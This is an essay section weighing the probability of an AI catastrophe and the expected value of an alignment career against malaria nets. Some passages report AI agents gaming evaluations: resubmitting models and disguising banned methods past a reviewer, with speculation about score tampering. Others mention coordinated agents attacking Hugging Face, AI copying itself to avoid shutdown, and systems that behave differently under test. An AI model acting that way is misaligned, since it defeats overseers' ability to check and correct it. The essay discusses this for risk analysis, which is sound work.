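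In May and June 2026, the panel considered an AI catastrophe on the scale used in the tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers for a slow case, in which AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, and a rapid case, in which it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

| Progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
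|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

An estimate that doesn't assume either speed should presumably lie between 2% and 10% for 2100. The estimates are for a disaster that could leave nine tenths of humanity alive, so these experts must think extinction is even less likely.

Superforecasters gave a 70% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050, while experts gave 62%. Superforecasters differ from more worried people mainly over whether the harm will become a catastrophe that nobody can stop.

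### Two months of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute also tested whether long discussion would bring people with very different estimates to agree. Its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an eight-week project in the spring of 2023 with 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were concerned about AI. At the start, the median sceptic put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.1%, and the median concerned participant put it at 25%. By the end, the medians were 0.12% and 20%.

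The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so ignorance of each other's views can't explain much of their disagreement. They also agreed that AI would probably surpass people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned.

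They disagreed about what would happen next. The concerned group's median forecast for when AI would replace people as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics thought that killing everyone would remain difficult even for very advanced AI, and they expected society to respond better to the danger. They usually reasoned from how slowly the world changes, while the concerned group reasoned from the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived.

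The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing in that time. Much of the original gap was therefore about timing and about which outcomes count as catastrophic. Timing still matters to someone choosing a career now, who has far less reason to work on a danger that is centuries away.

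Participants also looked for questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds. One of the best they found was whether METR or a similar group would conclude that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down, but they expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the sceptics and the concerned group. The sceptics were generally unmoved by theory but said they would respond to demonstrations of dangerous behaviour, so the attack on Hugging Face should concern them more than another argument would. Still, they expect most of their disagreement with the concerned group to remain unresolved in 2030.

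The 20% is not a typical expert's estimate. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and other effective altruists had recommended the concerned participants, and the institute chose both groups because they disagreed. One reader thought it counted against the concerned group that its arguments failed to persuade people with good forecasting records. He added that people who have devoted their careers to AI risk have more to lose by changing their minds. These are fair reasons to lower the 20%, but those forecasters also underestimated AI progress, which is a reason not to adopt their 0.12% unchanged.

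### No reference class, theory or track record

Narayanan and Kapoor, who see AI as a normal technology, think estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe are too unreliable to guide policy. They consider three ways of supporting a probability and argue that none of them works for human extinction caused by AI.

An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from the records of millions of drivers. Those drivers are a reference class, a group of similar cases to count. Very capable AI has no reference class, and the extinction of large mammals is too loosely similar to our situation for us to estimate a rate from it.

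The chance that AI will cause human extinction can't be calculated the way astronomers calculate the chance that a newly found asteroid will hit the Earth. Astronomers can use well-tested laws of motion even if no asteroid like it has ever hit the Earth, but there is no tested theory of how an AI system's abilities and goals could lead to extinction.

That leaves judgement, which we may trust if the person has often been right about similar questions. But a good record of forecasting elections and wars is weak evidence of skill at forecasting very rare events. If one forecaster gives such events a 1% chance and another gives them 0.1%, both will look right nearly every time. It could take hundreds of comparable cases to tell which was better, and for extinction we have none.

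Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, similarly objects in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims must be open to disproof, or they come to resemble religious ones. Our survival would not disprove an estimated 10% chance of extinction. People can test some of the claims behind such an estimate, such as whether AI systems behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested, but not the number itself.

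These criticisms are largely right about the evidence. The usual reply is that a government still has to decide what to do, and its decision will make sense only for some probabilities of catastrophe. As calculated earlier, spending $10 billion on AI safety passes the US government's cost-benefit test if it lowers the risk of catastrophe over the decade by at least 1 in 65,000. If officials agree that the money would remove a fiftieth of the risk, but refuse to spend it because nobody knows how large the risk is, they are acting as though the risk were below about 0.08%. That is also an estimate, and it has no better reference class than an estimate of 10% does.

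Grace and colleagues similarly defend their survey by saying that educated guesses, though unreliable, are all anyone has to go on. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton as saying that nobody knows how to estimate the risk, but that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade does not seem unreasonable.

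The reply has limits, because a refusal to spend shows only that officials are acting as though the benefit were too small. They might doubt that the money would remove a fiftieth of the risk. They can also choose measures that are worthwhile at almost any probability, such as the computer security and DNA screening that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. People cannot avoid estimating the probability when an option is worthwhile only if the risk is high enough, such as a career in alignment instead of one fighting malaria.

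### Shrinking a large claim

Holden Karnofsky, who developed the scale, tractability and neglectedness scheme, has proposed a way to use an unreliable estimate without taking it at face value. Before reading a charity's figures, a donor has some idea of how much good charities usually do, which statisticians call a prior. Karnofsky says the donor should combine this prior with the charity's estimate, giving more weight to whichever is more precise.

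Suppose the donor's prior is a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that most projects score between −1 and 1. If errors in the estimate also follow a bell curve, the rule is:

adjusted value = claimed value / (1 + error²)

| Claimed value | Error (standard deviation) | Adjusted value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 5 |
| 100 | 1 | 50 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.01 |

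A claim of 10 with an error of 1 keeps half its value, but a claim of 100 with an error of 100 loses nearly all its value. If the error is always as large as the claim, a larger claim is worth less than a smaller one, so Pascal's mugger would weaken his case by promising more.

Such a drastic reduction depends on assuming that the value of projects follows a bell curve, which makes a project 100 standard deviations above average practically impossible. Values might instead vary by multiples. If they often differ by a factor of ten, and a claim of 100 times the typical value could easily be wrong by a factor of 100, applying the same method to the logarithms of the values gives a best guess of about 2.5 times the typical value, rather than a hundredth of it.

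In the earlier example, an alignment worker saves about nine times as many lives as malaria nets for the same money. Suppose a donor expects such projects to be about as good as nets, give or take a factor of three, and thinks the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The donor's best guess then falls from nine times as good as nets to about one and a half times. If the donor instead expects a typical project to do only a tenth as much good as nets, the best guess falls to about a quarter as good. GiveWell chose nets because they do better than most charities, so the lower expectation is reasonable if the donor knows nothing else about the project.

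A critic on LessWrong argued that this method doesn't rule out charities that work on existential risk, because a prior strict enough to dismiss them would imply that certain events are extremely unlikely, and we have no grounds for being so confident of that. Karnofsky agreed with the conclusion. He had claimed that a charity can't rely on a tiny chance of an enormous benefit without a strong case that its work will succeed, not that a high estimate must be wrong.

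He disagreed about what the prior implies. The prior describes how much better one project is than another, so a donor can doubt that a project has a huge advantage without thinking any particular event nearly impossible. For example, the alternative may have benefits that the comparison leaves out, since people whose lives are saved go on to help others. He also denied that a very low prior probability is always hard to overcome with evidence. If someone picks a whole number at random between 1 and 10^100, each number has a probability of about 1 in 10^100, yet you will believe them when they tell you which one they picked.

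Yudkowsky, who took part in the discussion, also thought that people worried about existential risk should not argue from tiny probabilities. He expected that the same money could be better spent on projects with a moderate chance of working. By the end, the two sides disagreed mainly about how strong a case a charity has to make.

Chappell explains why some tiny probabilities don't need much shrinking. He points out that as an electorate grows, the chance that one vote decides the result falls roughly in proportion, but the number of people affected rises. Voting to help others would therefore be about as worthwhile with ten billion voters as with ten million. We can rely on the tiny probability here because we understand how elections work. Chappell distrusts probabilities that people have more or less made up, and suggests applying Karnofsky's adjustment to those.

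On this test, alignment falls between voting and the mugging. Researchers can measure how often AI systems misbehave, but not how often misbehaviour would end in extinction. After studying the same arguments, the two groups in the adversarial collaboration gave estimates that differed by a factor of about 170, so neither estimate deserves as much trust as the odds of a tied election.

### "Surely it's at least 1%"

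People who can't establish a claim's probability often argue that it is at least 1%, and that 1% is enough when the stakes are so high. Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, objects that this offers a number in place of evidence.

Thorstad's main example is the time of perils, the idea that the risk of extinction is high now but will soon fall to almost nothing. Chappell had argued that even a 1% chance of this would make the future enormously valuable in expectation. Thorstad answers that anyone can invent claims of the same kind, such as that everyone in the future will be tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever. If high stakes were enough to justify assigning a claim a 1% chance, we would have to assign this one a 1% chance too.

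Most detailed claims about the distant future must have tiny probabilities, because they contradict one another. At most 100 incompatible futures can have a 1% chance each, and people can describe far more than 100. Thorstad therefore starts from a very low probability for any such claim, including the time of perils hypothesis, and wants an argument before raising it.

He also warns against making this move repeatedly. Someone might give a 1% chance each to the time of perils, an enormous future population, and the view that tiny chances of vast value should decide what we do. If these are independent, the chance that all three are right is one in a million, so a longtermist estimate that relies on all three shrinks by a factor of a million, however large it was to begin with.

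Chappell replied in a comment that Thorstad had misread him. He said he was explaining how expected value works, and that his 1% was an illustration for readers who already found it plausible. In the paper Chappell was criticising, Thorstad had called the arguments for the time of perils inconclusive, which isn't enough to dismiss it. Chappell also thinks the time of perils is far more credible than the carols. Another commenter suggested that the two really disagree about whether its probability is very low, and said he would side with Chappell if "very low" meant below 1 in 10,000.

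Both are partly right, since an inconclusive argument can leave a probability high enough to matter, but someone still has to justify that probability. Thorstad makes the same complaint about the claim that AI poses a significant existential risk in the near future. Advocates can offer more support for this claim, including laboratory tests, the July attack and the arguments about goals, although none of these establishes 1% or any other figure. The case based on people alive today is also less vulnerable to his warning about repetition, because it doesn't depend on the time of perils, a vast population or a willingness to act on very small probabilities.

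### Errors in the argument itself

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg have pointed out a problem for people who give very low estimates. An argument that a disaster is nearly impossible may contain a mistake, and the chance of a mistake can be much larger than the risk the argument describes. The full probability is:

P(disaster) = P(argument sound) × P(disaster if sound) + P(argument flawed) × P(disaster if flawed)

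Suppose a safety analysis puts the risk of a disaster at 1 in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the analysis is wrong, and a 1 in 100 chance of disaster in that case, the overall risk is about 1 in 100,000, or 10,000 times the stated figure. More careful arithmetic within the analysis would barely change the overall risk.

The result depends on how high the risk would be if the argument were flawed, and that estimate needs support too. A mistake in someone's proof that the mugger is lying doesn't make it likely that he has magic powers. If the estimate needed no support, the possibility of error would justify any alarming claim, and Thorstad's objection would apply again.

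For AI, the concerned group's view is a serious alternative to the sceptics'. The table shows the risk you get by giving some credence to the concerned group's 20% and the rest to the sceptics' 0.12%. The last column uses the earlier example, in which 600 workers remove a fiftieth of the risk and a catastrophe kills everyone now alive. For comparison, malaria nets would save about 1,450 lives for the cost of one worker.

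| Credence in the 20% estimate | Combined risk | Expected lives saved by one worker |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.12% | 330 |
| 2% | 0.5% | 1,400 |
| 10% | 2.1% | 5,800 |
| 50% | 10% | 27,500 |
| 100% | 20% | 55,000 |

A little doubt raises the sceptics' estimate proportionally far more than it lowers the concerned group's. A sceptic who gives the concerned group a 10% chance of being right should multiply her estimate by 17, while a concerned person who gives the sceptics the same chance should lower hers only from 20% to 18%.

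### How wide the range should be

Unreliable evidence widens the range of reasonable estimates, but it doesn't always lower them. Doubt about an argument for danger is a reason to lower a high estimate, but a low estimate should rise if the argument for safety behind it is doubtful. Karnofsky's adjustment usually lowers the claimed benefit of a project that sounds exceptionally good, which is different from lowering the probability of the catastrophe.

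A range of roughly 0.5% to 20% seems defensible for the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. Most of the survey and panel medians fall inside it, though several come from questions that set no deadline or concern a less severe disaster. The superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction is just below it. Estimates of 99% or close to zero require more confidence about unprecedented events than anyone has justified.

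The range spans a factor of 40, and at its low end alignment and malaria nets save about the same number of people alive today. A sceptic who starts from 0.12% can put the risk clearly below this range only if they are more than 98% sure that the concerned group's estimate is wrong. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament were, on average, about 90% sure that certain AI advances would not happen by particular dates, but they did.

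## How much additional work lowers the risk

Suppose the risk of an AI catastrophe is 10%, within the range of 0.5% to 20%. That alone doesn't show that one more person should work on preventing it, because extra work may not be able to reduce most of that risk. Similarly, a 50% chance of hell was no reason in itself to pay Thornley's stranger.

If the risk of an AI catastrophe is 10%, it happens in 100 of every 1,000 futures that are equally likely on what we know today. In the other 900, humanity avoids it without any extra work, because alignment is easy, the people already working on it succeed, or AI never becomes dangerous enough. Perhaps in 60 of the 100, alignment is too hard for anyone to solve in time, and in another 30 researchers solve it but a careless company ignores the solution. More research would have prevented the catastrophe in the remaining 10. Someone who thinks that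 last number should be zero can accept the 10% risk and still see no point in more alignment research.

The 60, 30 and 10 are invented, and people who worry about AI disagree about the real numbers. *Where I Am Donating in 2024* argues that alignment research may well not succeed before superintelligent AI arrives, and favours funding campaigns for governments to pause or slow AI development. On this view, most of the preventable catastrophes are among the 90 futures where research fails or has no effect, and more time or stricter rules might prevent some of them.

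### What one career achieves

If more research would prevent the catastrophe in 10 of the 100 bad futures, it would remove a tenth of the risk. Suppose this takes 10,000 people, each working on alignment for a whole career. The average difference made by each career is:

10% × 1/10 ÷ 10,000 = 1 in 1,000,000

With 8.2 billion people alive, the average alignment career saves about 8,200 lives in expectation. That is nearly six times the roughly 1,450 lives that malaria nets would save for the same money, at the earlier cost of $8 million per career.

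A graduate choosing a career needs to know how much the next worker would add, which is usually less than the average worker adds. The first researchers in a field can take the most promising problems, and later ones choose from what is left. If growing the field from 100 to 10,000 people removes the whole percentage point of risk, and each doubling removes the same amount, then each doubling removes about 0.15 points.

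| People already in the field | Difference made by the next one | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 46,000 | 178,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 460,000 | 17,800 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1.4 million | 5,900 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 4.6 million | 1,800 |

The worker who joins after 10,000 others achieves about a fifth of the average, which is only slightly better than bed nets. Even that assumes the job would otherwise stay empty. If another applicant would have done the job 90% as well, the person who gets it adds only a tenth of what the job achieves, plus whatever good the rejected applicant does elsewhere.

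Several pessimistic assumptions together can reduce the figure a thousandfold:

| Assumptions | Difference made by one career | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 1 in 1 million | 8,200 |
| The risk is 1%, not 10% | 1 in 10 million | 820 |
| The field also removes a hundredth of the risk, not a tenth | 1 in 100 million | 82 |
| The next worker also achieves only a tenth of the average | 1 in 1 billion | 8 |

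None of these assumptions is unreasonable. With all three, alignment work costs nearly $1 million per life saved, and bed nets save about 180 times as many people for the same money. This resembles the cases in Jones's model where the optimal spending is zero because the risk is low and money does little to reduce it.

### Published estimates

The best-known estimate on the Effective Altruism Forum is much higher. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* estimates that one career lowers the chance of existential catastrophe by about 50 in a million, or 50 microdooms. The post describes its models as extremely naive and assumes that the risk from AI is above 20%.

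Its main model assumes that returns are logarithmic and that a field of 100,000 people would lower the risk by 20 percentage points. Under these assumptions, adding one person to the 350 then in the field averts 49 microdooms. A second model assumes constant returns, with the risk falling by 10 points as the field grows from 350 to 10,000 people, and estimates that each career averts 10 microdooms. A third assumes that the existing 350 people are already lowering the risk by 10 points, and that a tenth of them account for nine tenths of that reduction. The average is then 286 microdooms per person, but the typical person averts 31.

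The main model's estimate depends heavily on the size of the field, as the post points out. With 3,000 people instead of 350 and everything else unchanged, the formula gives about 6 microdooms instead of 49.

| Estimate | Effect of one career, in microdooms |
|---|---|
| Forum post, average person in the unequal model | 286 |
| Forum post, main model with 350 people | 49 |
| Forum post, typical person in the unequal model | 31 |
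| Forum post, steady returns | 10 |
| Forum post, main model with 3,000 people | 6 |
| Worked example, average of 10,000 careers | 1 |
| Worked example, next worker after 10,000 | 0.2 |

Each of these models starts with an assumed total reduction in risk and divides it among the workers. The figure of 286, for example, is 10 percentage points divided by 350 people. The formula behind the figure of 49 also implies that the first 350 people had already lowered the risk by about 10 percentage points. That would be a remarkable achievement for such a small group, and the claim needs its own evidence. One commenter adds that most research has little value, that someone else would eventually have done some of it, and that its influence often fades soon after publication.

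A mistake in the baseline risk matters just as much. *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?* (Hazem, 2026) attributed a 0.75% estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe to Samotsvety, a forecasting group. The group's actual 2022 estimate was 25%, 33 times as high. Hazem corrected the error a month later and now endorses the post only as an illustration of sceptical assumptions. Rethink Priorities also warns that it is hard to have much confidence in any particular estimate of the value of reducing existential risk.

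### How neglected the problem still is

The 2025 count was 1,100 people at organisations that describe their work as AI safety, with about 600 doing technical research and 500 working on policy, advocacy and similar subjects. The same analyst counted about 400 people three years earlier. These figures leave out many academics and company researchers who do similar work under other names. In *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research*, a participant in the discussion estimates that roughly 2,000 people work in the field.

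Research from outside the specialist organisations is growing quickly. At three leading machine-learning conferences, safety papers rose from 0.3% of accepted papers in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, according to a count that used a language model to classify titles and abstracts. Only about one in six of the 2026 safety papers had an identifiable link to a specialist safety organisation or funder.

Funding has grown faster than the number of people in the field. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on course to commit over $1 billion in 2026. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey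 Irving. Only some of the money pays for alignment research. *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a page by the research training programme MATS, puts the technical team's grants at over $150 million in 2025, less than half of that year's total.

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders. Its figures add up to about $570 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026, though many of the figures are estimates and some money is counted twice because funders give to each other. The 2026 total would pay more than 9,000 alignment workers for a year at the $200,000 each assumed earlier, but much of it will go to computing power, policy work and higher salaries.

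If returns to money are logarithmic, tripling the field's budget cuts the effect of an extra dollar by two-thirds, so an estimate from 2024 could be badly out of date. To save lives as cheaply as malaria nets, the $1 billion from Coefficient Giving would have to lower the probability of extinction by about 1 in 45,000. That is a small part of a 10% risk, but Coefficient Giving gives no estimate of how much risk its grants remove.

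An extra worker may still be valuable, because people are scarcer than money. Coefficient Giving says that staff time is the main limit on its work and that there are more promising projects than people to carry them out. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* reports that dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance within several years, and predicts that a new grantmaker would direct more than $30 million in the first year. Both sources are partly recruitment appeals, so they may overstate the shortage. The grantmaker also can't take full credit for what the $30 million achieves, because the donor and the researchers contribute too. If all three claimed the whole reduction in risk, adding their claims would count it three times.

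Even more money may be coming. In *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Alexander Berger discusses a projection that the planned stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI could lead to about $40 billion a year in donations to all causes. But an earlier edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) notes that the big funders, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, had been in the field for a long time, and that AI's growing fame had not yet brought in much money from newly convinced donors.

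Governments and companies are contributing too. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project has over £27 million from backers that include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. Manifund expects the OpenAI Foundation, which gave nothing to AI safety in 2025, to give $250 million in 2026. Berger says government AI safety institutes have struggled to keep staff, and he sees a large role for philanthropy until governments are ready to regulate.

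Companies already have commercial reasons to fix faults that customers notice, so an extra researcher probably helps most by working on faults that appear only in rare circumstances or that a system hides during testing.

### Ten failures that researchers could reduce

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides the best recent evidence that work can reduce alignment problems. It tested whether AI agents acting as alignment researchers could correct ten known faults in small, freely available language models. The faults included deception, power-seeking, making up facts, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false beliefs).

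For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to two days. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, spent about 30 minutes training the model, and received a score on three to five standard tests. The score measured how much of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect result the method had closed. The agent could then see what the others had tried and improve on it. Agents could not copy answers from a stronger AI system or train on the test questions, and a method failed if it made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

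The agents reduced all ten faults. For each fault, the leading method also improved the model's results on a test the agents had never seen. The method chosen for wider testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. In longer simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the trained models did better than the originals in almost every comparison. But in two of the runs on sycophancy, the agents closed only 23% and 29% of the gap, so most of the fault remained.

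Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods, giving each up to eight hours. Their proposals covered seven of the ten faults. For all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human proposal, after about six hours of work on average. The comparison favours the agents because only they could test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck.

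In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an audit of all ten faults, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. Sonnet 5 had used only about 2,400 training examples. But it had been working to raise the score on that audit, so the 65% is weak evidence of how the model would do on faults that the audit doesn't cover.

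These results make it harder to argue that alignment research achieves nothing. But an agent costs about $4 an hour, while the human researchers were paid $150. If AI systems can fix known faults this cheaply, someone who chooses a career doing the same work will add little. People may contribute more by discovering new faults, designing tests for them and checking the automated researchers' work.

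### From known faults to unknown ones

The ten faults suited the experiment because researchers already had tests for them. Chen and colleagues point out that some faults have no test, either because they are new or because they were too minor in weaker systems to seem worth testing for. An automated researcher has no score to improve for those faults. Training also had to use several different tests, because improving the score on just one did not produce a general improvement.

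Other faults may appear only when systems work for days or in large groups. Short tests of one small model would not have revealed the coordination among the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Experiments on such systems take longer and cost more, so researchers can try fewer ideas. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment could therefore improve more slowly than capability.

The automated researchers could create risks themselves. Monitors found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a better score by chance, but others disguised banned methods to get them past the reviewer. None of these attempts produced a winning method. But these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and a more capable one might tamper with the scores or hide its mistakes in work that people can't easily check.

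The larger the share of the risk that comes from faults researchers can already measure, the more the study should raise our estimate of tractability. If these faults account for 20% of the total risk and further work removes half of that, the total falls by 10%, as in the worked example. If they account for only 2%, the same success lowers the total by 1%, as in the pessimistic version.

Researchers might get only one chance to prevent the most dangerous fault. When a method fails on a small model, they can retrain the model, but they may be unable to retrain a system that has already escaped their control. A method's success across several generations of models would be better evidence than success on any one of them, though the method would still be untested on a system capable of taking over.

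### When safety work makes things worse

Alignment research can raise the risk as well as lower it, for example by speeding up AI development. A method that makes a system follow instructions more reliably also makes the system easier to sell, and the revenue can pay for more powerful systems. That leaves other researchers less time to find the remaining faults.

Warning people about AI can have a similar effect. *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* quotes a speaker on the claim that publicity about the risks helped lead to the creation of DeepMind and OpenAI and sped up progress. The speaker doesn't endorse the claim and isn't sure that faster progress was bad, but thinks effective altruists have given the possibility too little attention.

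Another danger is false reassurance. Suppose a company thinks its new system would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if released, so there is only a 25% chance that it will release it. The overall risk is 5%. If alignment research halves the danger to 10%, and this encourages the company so much that it is certain to release the system, the overall risk doubles to 10% even though the system is safer.

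Rethink Priorities' model for comparing causes allows for this kind of harm. Its placeholder figures for a large alignment project amount to a 97.3% chance of no effect, a 1.9% chance of lowering the risk and a 0.8% chance of raising it. The placeholders also assume that any harm would be 30% as large as the benefit, so the possibility of harm reduces the project's expected value by about 13%. If the harm were as large as the benefit, the reduction would be 43%.

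Suppose one career in the worked example has a 60% chance of lowering the risk by 1 in a million and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount. The expected reduction is then 1 in 5 million, or about 1,640 lives, which is barely more than nets would save. If the chances are 55% and 45%, the career saves about 820 lives in expectation, fewer than nets would. Choosing a project that is likely to help can therefore matter as much as choosing to work on alignment.

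People in the field disagree about which projects lower the risk. One donor might pay for research inside AI companies, while another, who thinks that research helps the companies move faster, pays for a campaign to stop them. The effects of their donations then partly offset each other, so counting both as reductions in risk would exaggerate what the field achieves.

### If nobody can tell whether the work helps

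The calculation with 60% and 40% assumes that we can estimate the chance of doing harm. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen argues in *Maximal Cluelessness* that our evidence about the long-run effects of our actions may be too weak to justify any single probability, so we may have to use a range instead. If one option does more good on some probabilities in the range and less on others, someone who cares equally about everyone, now and in the future, has no reason to consider either option better.

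Suppose you think the chance that an alignment career helps is between 40% and 70%, but you can't narrow it further. If the career would lower the risk by 1 in a million if it helps and raise it by the same amount if it doesn't, its expected effect is somewhere between raising the risk by 1 in 5 million and lowering it by 1 in 2.5 million. The midpoint, 55%, would imply that the career helps slightly in expectation, but Mogensen objects that nothing in the evidence makes 55% more reasonable than 45%, which would imply that it does harm.

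In his 2025 work on unawareness, Anthony DiGiovanni argues that we haven't thought of many of the ways our actions could affect the distant future, and understand others only vaguely. A researcher can list the dangers of speeding up AI or reassuring a careless company, but can't assign probabilities to consequences nobody has imagined. On DiGiovanni's view, someone who tries to take all consequences into account may be unable to say whether alignment work does more good than harm.

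A person who can't rank two careers can still pick one, but can't claim that it had the higher expected value, so it isn't enough to reply that we have to choose something. Greaves and MacAskill reply that safety work only has to be more likely to help than to backfire, which is a better answer if we have some evidence that the work meets that condition. The experiments on the ten faults provide some evidence about the immediate effects, but not about how safer products would change the speed of AI development or the behaviour of governments.

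Another reply is to work towards a future in which people know more and can correct their mistakes. In *Why does (any particular) AI safety work reduce s-risks*, a discussion of risks of vast suffering, one participant recommends aiming for a "Long Reflection", a period in which humanity thinks carefully before making irreversible choices. Preventing extinction makes such a period more likely, but humanity might survive and never reflect. We also still need to know which projects make survival more likely. The same participant, who has spent a lot of time on AI safety, warns that people in that position are probably biased towards believing their work helps.

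Cluelessness is no reason to prefer malaria nets to alignment work, at least for someone who counts all future consequences. Saving a child affects who is born later, how economies grow and perhaps how AI develops, and we can't predict those effects any better than the effects of alignment work. Mogensen doubts that longtermists can even justify preferring the Against Malaria Foundation to a charity that grants the wishes of seriously ill children.

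A person can limit the problem by comparing only effects on people alive today. Strong evidence shows that bed nets save lives, but there is much weaker evidence about whether an alignment project lowers the risk in the coming decades. In that comparison, a researcher who can explain how a project might backfire, and what signs would reveal it, has a better case than one who relies on the field's good reputation.
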